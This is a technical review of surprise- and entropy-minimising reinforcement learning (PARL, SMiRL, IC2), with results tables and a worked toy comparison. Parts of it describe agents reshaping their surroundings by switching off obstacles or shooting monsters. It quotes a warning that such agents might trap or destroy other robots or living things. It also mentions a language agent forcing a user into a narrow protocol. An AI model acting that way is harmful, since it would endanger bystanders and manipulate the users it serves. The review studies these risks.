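The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state once the past is known. For a trajectory of states $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T$, it is

$$\bar h^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T H(X_{0:T})$$

PARL assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Earlier states then add nothing to the forecast, and the entropy rate is the average of a local entropy over the states the agent visits:

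$$l^\pi(x)=-\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y)$$

Here $P_\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ moves from state $x$ to state $y$ in one step.

An agent can have a low entropy rate without keeping to a few states. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves back and forth between states A and B, with a near-zero chance of staying in A for an extra step. (The example includes this chance because their theory doesn't allow perfectly regular cycles.) If the chance is 1%, the agent spends about half its time in each state, so its state entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two states. Its entropy rate is only 0.04 bits per step. In the long run, the entropy rate can't exceed the state entropy, because knowing the present state never makes the next one harder to predict on average.

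PARL maximises the usual discounted reward minus $k$ times the entropy rate:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-k\,\bar h^\pi$$

The first term is a discounted total and the second is an average per step, which makes $k$ hard to interpret. The paper also describes a version that averages both terms per step. In that version, the agent's reward at each step is $r+k\log P(x,u,y)$, where $P(x,u,y)$ is the probability that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to $y$. Each new state therefore reduces the reward by $k$ times the agent's surprise at reaching it.

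### A cost for each action

The local entropy depends on the whole policy, so an algorithm can't attach it to a single action as it would a reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that depends only on the state and the action:

$$s(x,u)=-\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y)$$

The surrogate counts the randomness of the environment but not that of the policy. Suppose a robot at a junction tosses a coin to choose left or right, and one time in ten the floor sends it the other way. The robot is equally likely to end up on either side, so the local entropy is 1 bit. Given the action, the only uncertainty is whether the floor diverts the robot, so the surrogate is 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Mutual information can't be negative, so the surrogate never exceeds the local entropy on average. If the policy is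 deterministic, the state fixes the action, and the surrogate equals the local entropy.

Let $\bar h_s^\pi$ be the long-run average of the surrogate. A standard theorem about average rewards guarantees that some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ minimises it. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\bar h^{\hat\pi}=\bar h_s^{\hat\pi}\le\bar h_s^{\pi}\le\bar h^{\pi}$$

The equality holds because $\hat\pi$ is deterministic. The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ minimises the surrogate, and the second because the surrogate never exceeds the true rate. So $\hat\pi$ also minimises the true entropy rate.

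The proof covers only deterministic policies. If the robot never slips, the surrogate is zero for every policy, including one that tosses a coin at each junction. That policy minimises the surrogate, but its true entropy rate is far from the minimum. Jarne Ornia and colleagues regard leaving out the policy's own randomness as useful, because the penalty then doesn't directly discourage exploration. But the coin tosses matter as much as the slips to a person trying to anticipate the robot.

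The argument also assumes that the agent sees the full state. If the agent sees only part of it, the entropy rate also depends on how observations arise from states and is much harder to estimate. The paper leaves that case to future work.

### The training loop

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it learns a model of its environment. The program repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy for a while and store the trajectory.
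2. Train the model to predict the average next state from the present state and action.
3. Estimate the surrogate entropy of each step from the model's squared prediction error, and average over the trajectory to get the entropy rate.
4. Work out whether each action led to more or less uncertainty than average, counting later steps as well as the present one.
5. Adjust the policy to raise the reward and lower the entropy rate, with weight $k$ on the entropy.
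6. Update the critics for reward and entropy.

Because step 4 includes later steps, PARL encourages steering, as RPC does.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues added the penalty to two existing algorithms. PAPPO is based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience, and PASAC is based on soft actor-critic. The program first trains the model on random behaviour, and it lets the agent learn for a time without the penalty, much as Lu and colleagues did with their bottleneck.

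The paper can use squared error in place of entropy because it assumes that next states follow a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its variance. (The printed formula lacks a factor of ½ before the logarithm of the variance, which has the same effect as doubling $k$.) The assumption fails when there are several distinct possibilities. If another car will be at one of two exact spots 10 metres apart, with equal odds, the uncertainty is 1 bit, but a model that predicts the average places the car halfway between them and is always wrong by 5 metres.

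The program also departs from the theory by using the variance itself instead of its logarithm, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as a step becomes certain. The paper's justification is that the two rise and fall together, which is true of a single step but not of averages. Suppose one agent's steps alternate between a variance of 1 and a variance of one millionth, while another's always have a variance of 0.1. The first agent has the lower average logarithm (−6.9 against −2.3), but the second has the lower average variance (0.1 against 0.5). The trained agents therefore try hardest to avoid large errors, which may be better for safety, but the proof about the entropy rate no longer applies to them.

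### Running robots

The first tests used three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each setting. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the entropy rate in brackets:

| Agent | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,466 (1.19) | 2,459 (0.80) | 4,151 (1.01) |
| PAPPO, $k=0.1$ | 2,047 (0.06) | 2,107 (−0.04) | 4,482 (0.31) |
| PAPPO, $k=0.25$ | 1,315 (−1.26) | 1,498 (−3.54) | 4,427 (−0.27) |
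| PAPPO, $k=0.5$ | 1,073 (−1.90) | 1,204 (−5.00) | 3,963 (−0.54) |

The entropy rates here are average logarithms of the squared prediction error, so they can be negative. On Ant, the drop from 0.80 to −5.00 means the model's typical error became about 18 times smaller.

These simulators have no randomness. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note in the first version of the paper that a perfect model would therefore predict every step, and the penalty would have no effect. The agents were avoiding movements that were hard for their model to learn, rather than chance events.

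An agent can make itself predictable by doing very little. With $k$ at 0.5, Ant stayed up for 988 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 735 under PPO, but earned a reward of 1.2 per step instead of 3.3. The standard version of this task gives the robot 1 per step for staying upright, so the most predictable Ant was probably making little progress.

HalfCheetah's reward rose slightly at moderate penalties. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces needlessly complicated movements, which the penalty discourages. The 8% gain at $k=0.1$ could be chance, since it is small compared with the spread of about 1,650 in each average. Removing the policy's randomness, by having the robots take its average action instead of a random draw, had a more consistent effect. It raised reward and lowered the entropy rate in all 15 combinations of robot and penalty that the paper reports.

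### The comparison with RPC

The appendix compares PASAC with RPC on three robots, with five training runs per setting. The cells again give reward and entropy rate:

| Agent | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAC, $k=1$ | 6,173 (−0.70) | 11,134 (−0.02) | 1,557 (−4.28) |
| PASAC, $k=0.5$ | 5,236 (−0.27) | 11,015 (0.07) | 2,645 (−3.69) |
| RPC, 2 bits | 2,085 (1.81) | 5,105 (2.94) | 2,667 (0.98) |
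| RPC, 5 bits | 5,640 (1.92) | 6,004 (2.55) | 2,457 (1.19) |

PASAC was far more predictable than RPC on every robot, and on HalfCheetah it also got nearly twice the reward. But the comparison favours PASAC, because PASAC trains on the quantity being measured. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also replaced RPC's encoder with one that passes the state through unchanged, so that both methods would predict the same thing. This meant RPC couldn't save bits by leaving detail out of its code. The results still show that limiting an agent's bits doesn't automatically give it a low entropy rate. The table has no plain soft actor-critic for comparison, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed to PASAC's results.

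### Slower on the highway, faster on the roundabout

PAPPO also drove in the simulator that Eysenbach and colleagues had adapted for RPC, on a highway and on a roundabout. The first version of the paper by Jarne Ornia and colleagues gives these averages, with speed in the paper's own units:

| Road | Agent | Reward | Steps per episode | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
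| Highway | PAPPO, $k=0.1$ | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway | PAPPO, $k=1$ | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout | PAPPO, $k=0.1$ | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout | PAPPO, $k=0.5$ | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| Roundabout | PAPPO, $k=1$ | 16.83 | 22.05 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, as RPC's driving agents did on a tight budget. They earned less per step because the task rewards speed, but more in total because their episodes lasted longer. According to the Farama Foundation's source code, an episode ends early if the car crashes or, in an optional setting, leaves the road. The faster-running variant limits episodes to 30 seconds. If the tests used that variant with one decision per second, the agent with $k=1$ hardly ever crashed, while PPO crashed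 in at least 19% of its episodes.

On the roundabout, the same penalty had the opposite effect on speed, and agents with $k$ at 0.5 or 1 kept a constant high speed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the agents crossed the roundabout as fast as they could because it is the main source of complexity. The entropy rate is an average over time, and a car that crosses quickly spends a smaller share of its time in traffic. Speed is also part of the task, which Farama Foundation's *Roundabout* describes as passing the roundabout as fast as possible while avoiding collisions.

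The agents did not avoid collisions. In the current version of Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, only a crash can end an episode before the time limit; leaving the roundabout doesn't. Unless the older version had a different rule, the drop in episode length from 33 steps to 22 means more crashes.

The spread of the episode lengths gives a rough idea of how many episodes ended in a crash. At $k=1$ the episodes averaged 22 steps, with a standard deviation of 17.7. The standard limit is 11 steps (11 seconds at one decision per second), so the tests must have used a longer one. A spread that wide is possible only if the limit was at least 37 steps, and at least 41% of the episodes must then have ended in a crash. If the limit was 40 steps, the figures would fit a crash in about half the episodes, typically around the fifth step.

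Crashes don't explain all of the lost reward. The faster agents earned 0.76 per step at $k=1$, compared with 0.89 for PPO, although the simulator gives more reward for higher speeds and a crash subtracts only about one step's reward. A car that is off the road gets no reward, so some of the agents may have run off it.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the driving agents learned to be more predictable. This is accurate for the agent's own model, whose typical error on the roundabout fell by about 63%, but they didn't test whether other drivers would find the car easier to predict, which was the original motivation. They acknowledge that they can't claim a low entropy rate is desirable in every application, and that avoiding uncertain situations may keep an agent from learning the best behaviour.

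### Going round the slippery floor and switching off the obstacles

Two small grid worlds in the appendix test whether agents avoid randomness when they easily can. In one, a robot must reach a green square without falling into lava. Much of the floor is slippery, and a robot on the slippery part has a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction. A dry path leads around it. PPO agents crossed the slippery floor, while PARL agents consistently steered around it on the path, repeating almost the same route each time.

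In the other, moving obstacles stand between the robot and its goal, and a switch near the robot stops them. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, or 0.95 if the agent used the switch, and −1 for a collision. PARL agents consistently switched the obstacles off and then crossed freely. They reshaped their environment, a behaviour the RPC experiments didn't test.

The switch was close by and using it reduced reward only slightly, a loss that avoiding collisions could outweigh even without a penalty on entropy. An agent that leaves the obstacles moving and collides with probability $p$ can expect at most $1-2p$, which is below 0.95 once $p$ exceeds 2.5%. The experiment therefore shows that PARL agents will reshape their surroundings when they can easily do so, but not how much reward they would give up to do it.

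PARL also gives an agent more reason than RPC does to reshape its environment, because the agent can't lower its penalty by ignoring detail. The entropy rate covers the whole state, including parts that have nothing to do with the task. An RPC agent can leave an irrelevant flickering light out of its code, but a PARL agent is penalised for the flicker at every step until it leaves the room or turns off the light.

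## Agents that minimise surprise: SMiRL and IC2

PARL agents lose reward when their next state is hard to predict from the current one. Berseth and colleagues had earlier developed SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), whose agents lose reward when they meet a state unlike those they have already met in the same episode, regardless of the order of those states. The agent that alternates between states A and B has almost no penalty under PARL, but would have a penalty of about 1 bit per step under SMiRL.

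SMiRL in its basic form also has no task reward, so its agents' behaviour shows what a preference for familiar states produces on its own. In the experiments described so far, a penalty on information or unpredictability competed with a reward for running, driving or reaching a goal.

### A reward for familiar states

During an episode, the program keeps running statistics $\theta_t$ on the states so far and fits a simple probability distribution to them. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for reaching the next state as

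$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$$

The reward is the negative of the agent's surprise. In a grid game, $\theta_t$ records how often each cell has held each kind of object. If a cell has usually been empty, filling it earns less reward than leaving it empty. For camera images, the program fits a normal distribution to each pixel. The statistics reset at the start of each episode.

The average surprise is an upper bound on the state entropy, and treating cells as independent can make that bound too high. For example, an agent that is equally likely to be in any of four cells has a state entropy of 2 bits. A model that treats the four cells as independent, each occupied a quarter of the time, gives an average surprise of 3.25 bits.

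With this reward, an agent can use only two of the four ways to need fewer bits. It can steer towards situations with little variety or reshape the ones it is in. Ignoring detail doesn't help, because the distribution covers the whole state. Predicting doesn't help either, because the distribution is an average over the past and takes no account of what happened a moment ago, so even a pendulum with a perfectly regular swing takes bits to encode at every step.

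The same state can be surprising early in an episode and ordinary later, so the reward depends on the agent's history. SMiRL therefore gives the policy an augmented state made up of the current state, the statistics $\theta_t$ and the step number. The agent can then learn how its actions change which states will be surprising later.

Suppose an agent is in a noisy room with four equally likely states, and has seen each of them three times in 12 steps. A door leads to a quiet room with a single state. To avoid infinite surprise at anything new, the program adds one to its count for each of the five states. Going through the door brings 4.1 bits of surprise and staying brings 2.1, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stay. But the quiet room becomes less surprising with every step there, and from the sixth step the surprise is below 2 bits. Over the remaining 88 steps of a 100-step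 episode, the total surprise is 61 bits if the agent leaves and averages at least 176 bits if it stays.

### Tetris, fireballs and a haunted house

In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and a player who never clears a row keeps producing new boards. Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* shows how SMiRL's learned distribution changes during a game. Over time, it assigns high probability to blocks in the bottom row only. This gives the agent a reason to clear rows before the board fills up, and it learns to play properly without receiving any points.

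Hugessen and colleagues repeated the Tetris experiment with five training runs and found that SMiRL agents consistently survived for the full 200 steps. They remark that minimising surprise was a better learning signal than the game's own reward for clearing rows. However, their appendix describes a different reward, zero at every step except for a penalty of 100 for losing. If the appendix is right, the result is less impressive, because SMiRL did better than a reward that gives almost no guidance during play.

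The reward at each step of a grid game is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. Extra steps therefore lower the agent's total reward, and in games that can end early it could do better by losing quickly. Hugessen and colleagues subtract a running average from the reward before training on it. A less surprising step than usual then earns a positive reward, which gives the agent a reason to keep playing.

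Berseth and colleagues also trained SMiRL agents on the shooting game Doom, on a simulated humanoid and in a haunted house. In Doom, the agents learned to dodge enemies' fireballs. The humanoid learned to hold a stable pose and avoid falling when outside forces disturbed it. In the haunted house, the agent had to escape enemies through a maze. It accepted more surprise at first, while moving through unfamiliar places, so that it would face less after escaping, like the agent that leaves the noisy room.

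Only the Tetris agent made a lasting change to its surroundings, by removing blocks. The agents in Doom and the haunted house moved out of the enemies' way, which is steering, and the humanoid controlled its own body. Each behaviour also happens to be what a player or designer would want, because chaos in these worlds mostly means the agent is losing.

### When there is little entropy to remove

SMiRL can achieve something only where an agent can reach a lower entropy than it would by acting at random. Hugessen and colleagues built two grid worlds to show this. In one, butterflies move at random and disappear when the agent catches them. The other is a maze with one exit, where only the agent moves.

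Surprise-minimising agents caught the butterflies, because each catch removes a source of change. In the maze they stood still. A random agent's entropy there comes only from its own movement, so an agent can remove it by stopping, and reaching the exit would not reduce it further. Agents trained to maximise surprise found the exit and avoided the butterflies, since free butterflies keep producing new arrangements.

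Hugessen and colleagues used the gap to let an agent choose between the two objectives. Before each episode, the program picks whether to reward or penalise surprise. After the episode, it scores the choice by how far the agent's state entropy ended up from a random agent's:

$$f=\left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}}-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

If a random agent's entropy is 100 bits, and minimising surprise leads to 60 bits while maximising it leads to 110, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the program will mostly choose to minimise surprise. This works well in the maze, in Tetris and on a large butterfly grid, where the adaptive agent caught more than half the butterflies. But when butterflies are very dense, even a random agent catches many of them. Avoiding them then changes the entropy more than catching them does, so the adaptive agent learns to avoid them. The score measures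 how much the agent can change the entropy, not whether the change is useful.

The experiments also included Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road. The surprise-minimising agent, which received camera-like images of the game, scored zero. The player can't stop the traffic, so the agent probably found nothing better than staying put. Of these experiments, Freeway is the most similar to the RPC driving tasks, where the agents also had no way to make other vehicles predictable.

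A follow-up, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), reports less favourable figures for the butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar trained each method 15 times on small versions of both grids. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker, 2.45 for a simulated policy that couldn't see the butterflies, and 4.11 for an agent trained on the task itself. In the maze, SMiRL almost never reached the exit. It trained on the butterflies for only 250,000 steps, a fortieth as many as Hugessen and colleagues used, so its margin over chance may be small partly because it hadn't finished learning.

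Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent, PRIME, seeks information about how its world works and, once it has little left to learn, prefers actions with less random outcomes. It caught 3.47 butterflies, and at its best reached the exit in 79% of recent episodes, although this fell to 4% by the end of training. It caught butterflies mainly for novelty. The program counts how often the agent has met each situation, and the number of butterflies still alive is part of the situation, so every catch leads to new situations. An observer who saw only the catching couldn't tell whether the agent was seeking order or novelty. An existing curiosity method also did well in both worlds, catching 3.26 butterflies and reliably reaching the exit at its peak, so these two tests don't show that PRIME's more complex objective is necessary.

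### The dark-room problem

The agent that stands still in a maze illustrates an old objection to theories that say everything people and animals do serves to reduce errors in their predictions. Sun and Firestone asked in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) why such a creature would ever leave a dark, empty room, where almost nothing unpredictable happens. Hunger doesn't answer the question, because a creature lying in the dark could predict that it would grow hungrier.

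One answer is that surprise depends on what a creature already expects. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish the entropy of a creature's states from the entropy of those states given the creature's own model of the world. An animal may have evolved to expect food, water and company, in which case a dark room would be highly surprising. Sun and Firestone reply that if people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, such expectations can be made to fit any possible behaviour, so the theory doesn't explain any of it.

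Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answer in *Curious Inferences* that a creature that minimises its prediction errors over the long term has to explore, and so will leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone had already doubted that this explains every case, since people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry.

For trained agents, both answers to the dark-room problem depend on the design. SMiRL builds its statistics from scratch in each episode, so the agent has no built-in aversion to dark rooms unless a designer adds one. It does plan ahead, but it gains nothing from exploring if the dark room stays quiet for the rest of the episode. SMiRL agents have stayed active in Tetris and Doom because these games have no quiet place to go.

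### Entropy of observations, beliefs and visits

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), a method for agents that see only part of their world. Such an agent can stop seeing a moving object by looking away, although the object keeps moving. IC2 is meant to make the agent deal with the source of change instead of avoiding it.

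The IC2 paper describes an agent outdoors with a goat. If the agent minimises the entropy of its observations, it only has to find a view with no goat and little weather. If it minimises the entropy of its beliefs, it has to find the goat and keep track of it, but the goat can move as long as its movement is predictable. If it minimises the entropy of its latent visitation, meaning the spread of everything it has believed about the world over the whole episode, it has to know where the goat is and keep it from moving, perhaps by building a fence.

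To have beliefs about things out of sight, the agent learns a model that takes in past images and actions and produces a probability distribution $q_t(z)$ over hidden states of the world. The latent visitation $\bar q(z)$ is the average of these distributions over the episode. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar q)=\frac1T\sum_t H(q_t)+\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$$

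The agent's uncertainty at each moment makes up one part, and the movement of its beliefs over time makes up the other. For a particle that jumps at random among four cells at every step, the quantities in bits are:

| What the agent does | Entropy of observations | Entropy of beliefs | Entropy of latent visitation | Movement of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides and never sees the particle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
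| Watches the particle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Has stopped the particle and knows where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the entropy of latent visitation distinguishes the agent that stops the particle from the other two. But Rhinehart and colleagues' IC2 reward, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$, penalises only the movement of beliefs, so hiding and stopping the particle score equally well in the idealised example. They left out the penalty on uncertainty to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader range of conditions it can keep stable. They also tested a reward that includes both parts, called niche creation, which amounts to SMiRL applied to beliefs.

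An agent can't control what its model doesn't represent, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploring policy to visit places where the predictions of an ensemble of seven models differed. Data from the exploring policy trained the shared model, so the controlling agent could learn that moving objects existed, but the controlling policy didn't train on that data directly.

### Hiding, watching and stopping

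The clearest comparison used a world with two rooms, one empty and one containing particles that bounce off the walls. The agent sees a small square around itself and can permanently stop a particle in view by "tagging" it. The world comes in two sizes, a small version with 25 cells and two particles, and a large version with 225 cells and five particles. In the large version, the agent sees 25 cells at a time.

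SMiRL agents often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. Agents rewarded for gaining information about the hidden state went to the busy room and watched the particles without stopping them. IC2 agents sought out the particles and stopped them.

SMiRL was at a disadvantage here because its distribution covered only what the agent could see. Berseth and colleagues had designed it for agents that see the full state and so gain nothing from hiding. With a restricted view, the agents took the easy option of steering away from whatever they couldn't predict.

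The reward for gaining information is closely related to RPC. It measures how far the agent's new belief departs from what its model predicted a step earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q_t(z_t)}{p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}\right]$$

This has the same form as RPC's information cost, but the agent here tries to increase it. Reversing its sign would discourage the agent from watching the particles. An RPC agent could also avoid the information cost by leaving the particles out of its code, since nothing requires the code to describe them. Rhinehart and colleagues train their model to reproduce the images, so their agents can't as easily leave out a particle they have seen.

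### Monsters and a bouncing box

The agents could remove change in other ways in two three-dimensional tasks. In one, a Doom arena, the agent stands in the middle while monsters approach, and it can only turn left, turn right or shoot. The IC2 agent usually kept turning in one direction and shot monsters reliably. The information-gaining agent found a nearby monster and kept it in view, because the monster's random movements were a steady source of information.

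The niche-creation agent combined reshaping with steering. It shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth over the area it had just cleared, so that few others came into view. Rhinehart and colleagues think IC2 did better because its reward doesn't penalise uncertainty, which leaves the agent freer to look for more monsters.

In the other task, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it when close by. IC2 agents walked up to the box and froze it. Agents rewarded for information gain as well as niche creation tended to trap the box against a wall with their bodies, where it kept bouncing in the narrow gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this small movement continued to supply information. These agents did slightly better at keeping the box captured, but IC2 agents left less entropy in its position.

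Capturing the box required planning, because both the IC2 reward and the niche-creation reward fell as the agent approached it and rose again only once the box was in place. The later gain outweighs the loss if the episode is long enough.

Across the tasks, IC2 and the mixed reward gave agents the most control over moving objects. Both are altered versions of the niche-creation reward, which matches the theory most closely but gave less control. Each result comes from three training runs with 50 test episodes each, enough to show large differences in behaviour but not to rank similar rewards.

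These agents repeatedly reshaped their surroundings without being told to. But Rhinehart and colleagues chose worlds with moving things that the agent could affect, and gave it a simple action that stopped or removed them. There was also no task reward for the agent to lose by freezing the box or shooting a monster, whereas PARL agents gave up 0.05 in reward to switch off their obstacles. The IC2 experiments show that an agent that can't ignore a source of change will often eliminate it, but they didn't measure how much it would sacrifice to do so.

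Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots used a niche-based reward in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They add that an agent without safeguards might learn to trap or destroy nearby living things, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more.

### Finding out or overwriting

An agent that has to know the final position of 20 hidden switches can inspect them all, which takes 20 bits of memory if each is equally likely to be on or off. If a lever turns every switch off, the agent can pull it instead and know the answer without remembering anything. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent can predict its target perfectly while holding no information about the initial hidden state, if it overwrites the target before making the prediction.

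Csaky also shows that for any number of hidden bits, there are worlds where an agent trained only on the accuracy of its final prediction will choose to overwrite and learn none of those bits. IC2's agents, by contrast, had to find a particle before they could stop it, so they learned something about the world. A more powerful action, like the reset button in Touchette and Lloyd's example, would have made finding the particle unnecessary.

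As a remedy, Csaky proposes rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty about a chosen set of facts, and counting control as useful only if it helps reveal those facts or affects the task. The designer then has to decide which facts matter. One of Csaky's examples of the problem is a language agent that makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without finding out what the user wanted.

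## The objectives compared in one worked example

All the agents described so far lose reward in proportion to a number of bits, but they count the bits of different things. To show how much this matters, this section applies each method's definition to a small invented world. The resulting figures are not from experiments in any of the papers.

An agent stands in a room with a light and two buttons. At every step the light turns red or green with equal odds, whatever it did before. Pressing the button of the matching colour earns 1, and pressing the other earns nothing. The agent can do any of the following:

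- track the light and always press the matching button, which earns 1 per step
- ignore the light and always press red, which earns 0.5 on average
- toss a coin for each press, which also earns 0.5
- leave for good and go to a quiet room, where a single button pays 0.6 per step
- jam the light on red for a one-off cost of K, then press red and earn 1 per step

A second light, in a separate world with the same options, alternates strictly between red and green.

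Suppose every prior and every learned predictor is as good as its inputs allow. The counts below are long-run averages per step, so they leave out one-off contributions, such as the surprise of entering the quiet room.

### What each agent counts as its state

A per-observation bottleneck compares the agent's response to the light with its average response over time. RPC compares the agent's code with a prediction made from the previous code and action. SPAC uses only the button presses and predicts each one from up to 20 earlier presses. In all three, the light affects the objective only if it influences the agent's code or actions, so the agent largely decides what counts.

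TERL penalises button presses that are hard to predict for a network that knows the agent's codes for the present and next colours.

PARL's entropy rate covers the full state of the environment, which here means the colour of the light and the room the agent is in. SMiRL also covers the full state, but when the agent can see only part of the world, either its observation or its model's belief could stand in for the state. Rhinehart and colleagues call this choice a matter of interpretation, and they tested both options. IC2 uses beliefs, which also cover things the agent can't see.

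*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, notes that how surprised an agent is depends on which kinds of observation its state includes. It suggests that designers could specify tasks by choosing these observations.

A designer can also decide what counts as familiar. Suppose SMiRL's statistics begin with 98 imaginary sightings of a red light, and the program adds one to each colour's count. Red then brings 0.01 bits of surprise and green brings 6.6, so the agent has a reason to jam the light on red before it has seen either colour. Berseth and colleagues similarly started the statistics in Tetris with a picture of a box pattern or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture.

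### The random light

These are the bits per step for each way of dealing with the random light:

| Objective | Track | Always press red | Toss a coin | Leave | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-observation bottleneck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RPC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPAC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TERL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy rate (PARL) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| SMiRL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
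| IC2, full objective | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IC2, reward used in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Where the table gives "0 or 1", the count is 0 if the state covers only the agent's own room and 1 if it includes the light next door.

An agent penalised for using information can stand in front of the random light without penalty, as long as it doesn't respond to the light. If it is instead penalised for entropy or surprise, it loses a bit at every step in that room, whatever it does with the buttons.

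The two kinds of agent therefore react differently as the penalty per bit, λ, rises. An agent penalised for using information gradually stops watching. At λ = 0.5 it presses the correct button 80% of the time, as at the junction with the hidden exit. At λ = 0.84 it is correct about 70% of the time and uses 0.11 bits per step. Its net reward is then 0.6, the same as in the quiet room, so it leaves if λ is any higher.

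An agent penalised for entropy tracks the light perfectly for as long as it stays, because looking away wouldn't reduce the penalty. If its state covers only its own room, it earns $1-\lambda$ by staying and 0.6 by leaving, so it leaves once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. The same calculation applies to SMiRL when it is combined with a task reward, which Berseth and colleagues also tried. If the state includes both rooms, leaving earns only $0.6-\lambda$, so staying is better whatever the value of $\lambda$.

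The difference is greatest when the quiet room gives no reward. With a penalty of 2 per bit, the agent penalised for information stays with the light, is right 59% of the time and has a net reward of 0.54. It can always get 0.5 by pressing red and ignoring the light, so it would never accept less. The agent penalised for entropy in its own room has a net reward of −1 if it stays, so it gives up the task and leaves.

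Jamming the light reduces every count to zero and keeps the full reward. Compared with tracking, it saves one bit per step under every objective except TERL's. Whether that saving outweighs K depends on the penalty per bit and the time remaining.

TERL's objective penalises only the coin toss, as it did at the junction. Here the agent can't avoid that penalty, because the next colour gives no information about its last press. At the junction, the agent's next position did reveal its last action.

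Soft actor-critic, which Eysenbach and colleagues show to be a special case of their method, scores these policies the opposite way. It penalises departures from a uniform prior, so the penalty is 0 bits for tossing a coin and 1 bit each for tracking and always pressing red. TERL keeps soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, so a coin-tossing TERL agent would start out with a small net bonus at the published settings.

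SPAC's predictor has no access to the light, as You et al. objected, but SPAC and TERL measure different kinds of predictability. A person who can see the light could predict every press of a tracking agent, which matches TERL's count of 0. A person who sees only the buttons would do no better than chance, which matches SPAC's count of 1.

### The alternating light

The coin toss is omitted here, because it adds nothing new:

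| Objective | Track | Always press red | Leave | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-observation bottleneck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RPC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TERL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy rate (PARL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMiRL | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| IC2, full objective | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IC2, reward used in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the light changes on a fixed schedule, an RPC agent needs one bit to learn the starting colour and can then predict every later one, so it has no reason to jam the light. A SMiRL agent incurs the same penalty for this light as for the random one, so it has the same reason to jam either.

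*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) explains how such differences arise by measuring how the entropy of a block of successive observations grows with the block's length. For the random light, a block of $L$ observations has an entropy of $L$ bits. For the alternating light, a block of any length has an entropy of 1 bit, because the first colour determines the rest. SMiRL and the per-observation bottleneck use only blocks of one observation, for which both lights have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy rate is the growth per extra observation in very long blocks, which is 1 bit for the random light and 0 for the alternating one.

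More complicated cycles need more bits at the start. If a light repeats a 16-step pattern, specifying the starting point takes 4 bits, and the steps after that take none.

Over a short episode, SMiRL even treats the alternating light as slightly worse than the random one. If the program again adds one to each count and an episode lasts 100 steps, a light that stays red produces a total of 6.7 bits of surprise, the random light produces 102.3 on average, and the alternating light produces 103.0. The random light produces less surprise than the alternating one because it usually shows one colour a little more often than the other, which makes that colour slightly less surprising, while the alternating light always stays as close to an even split as possible.

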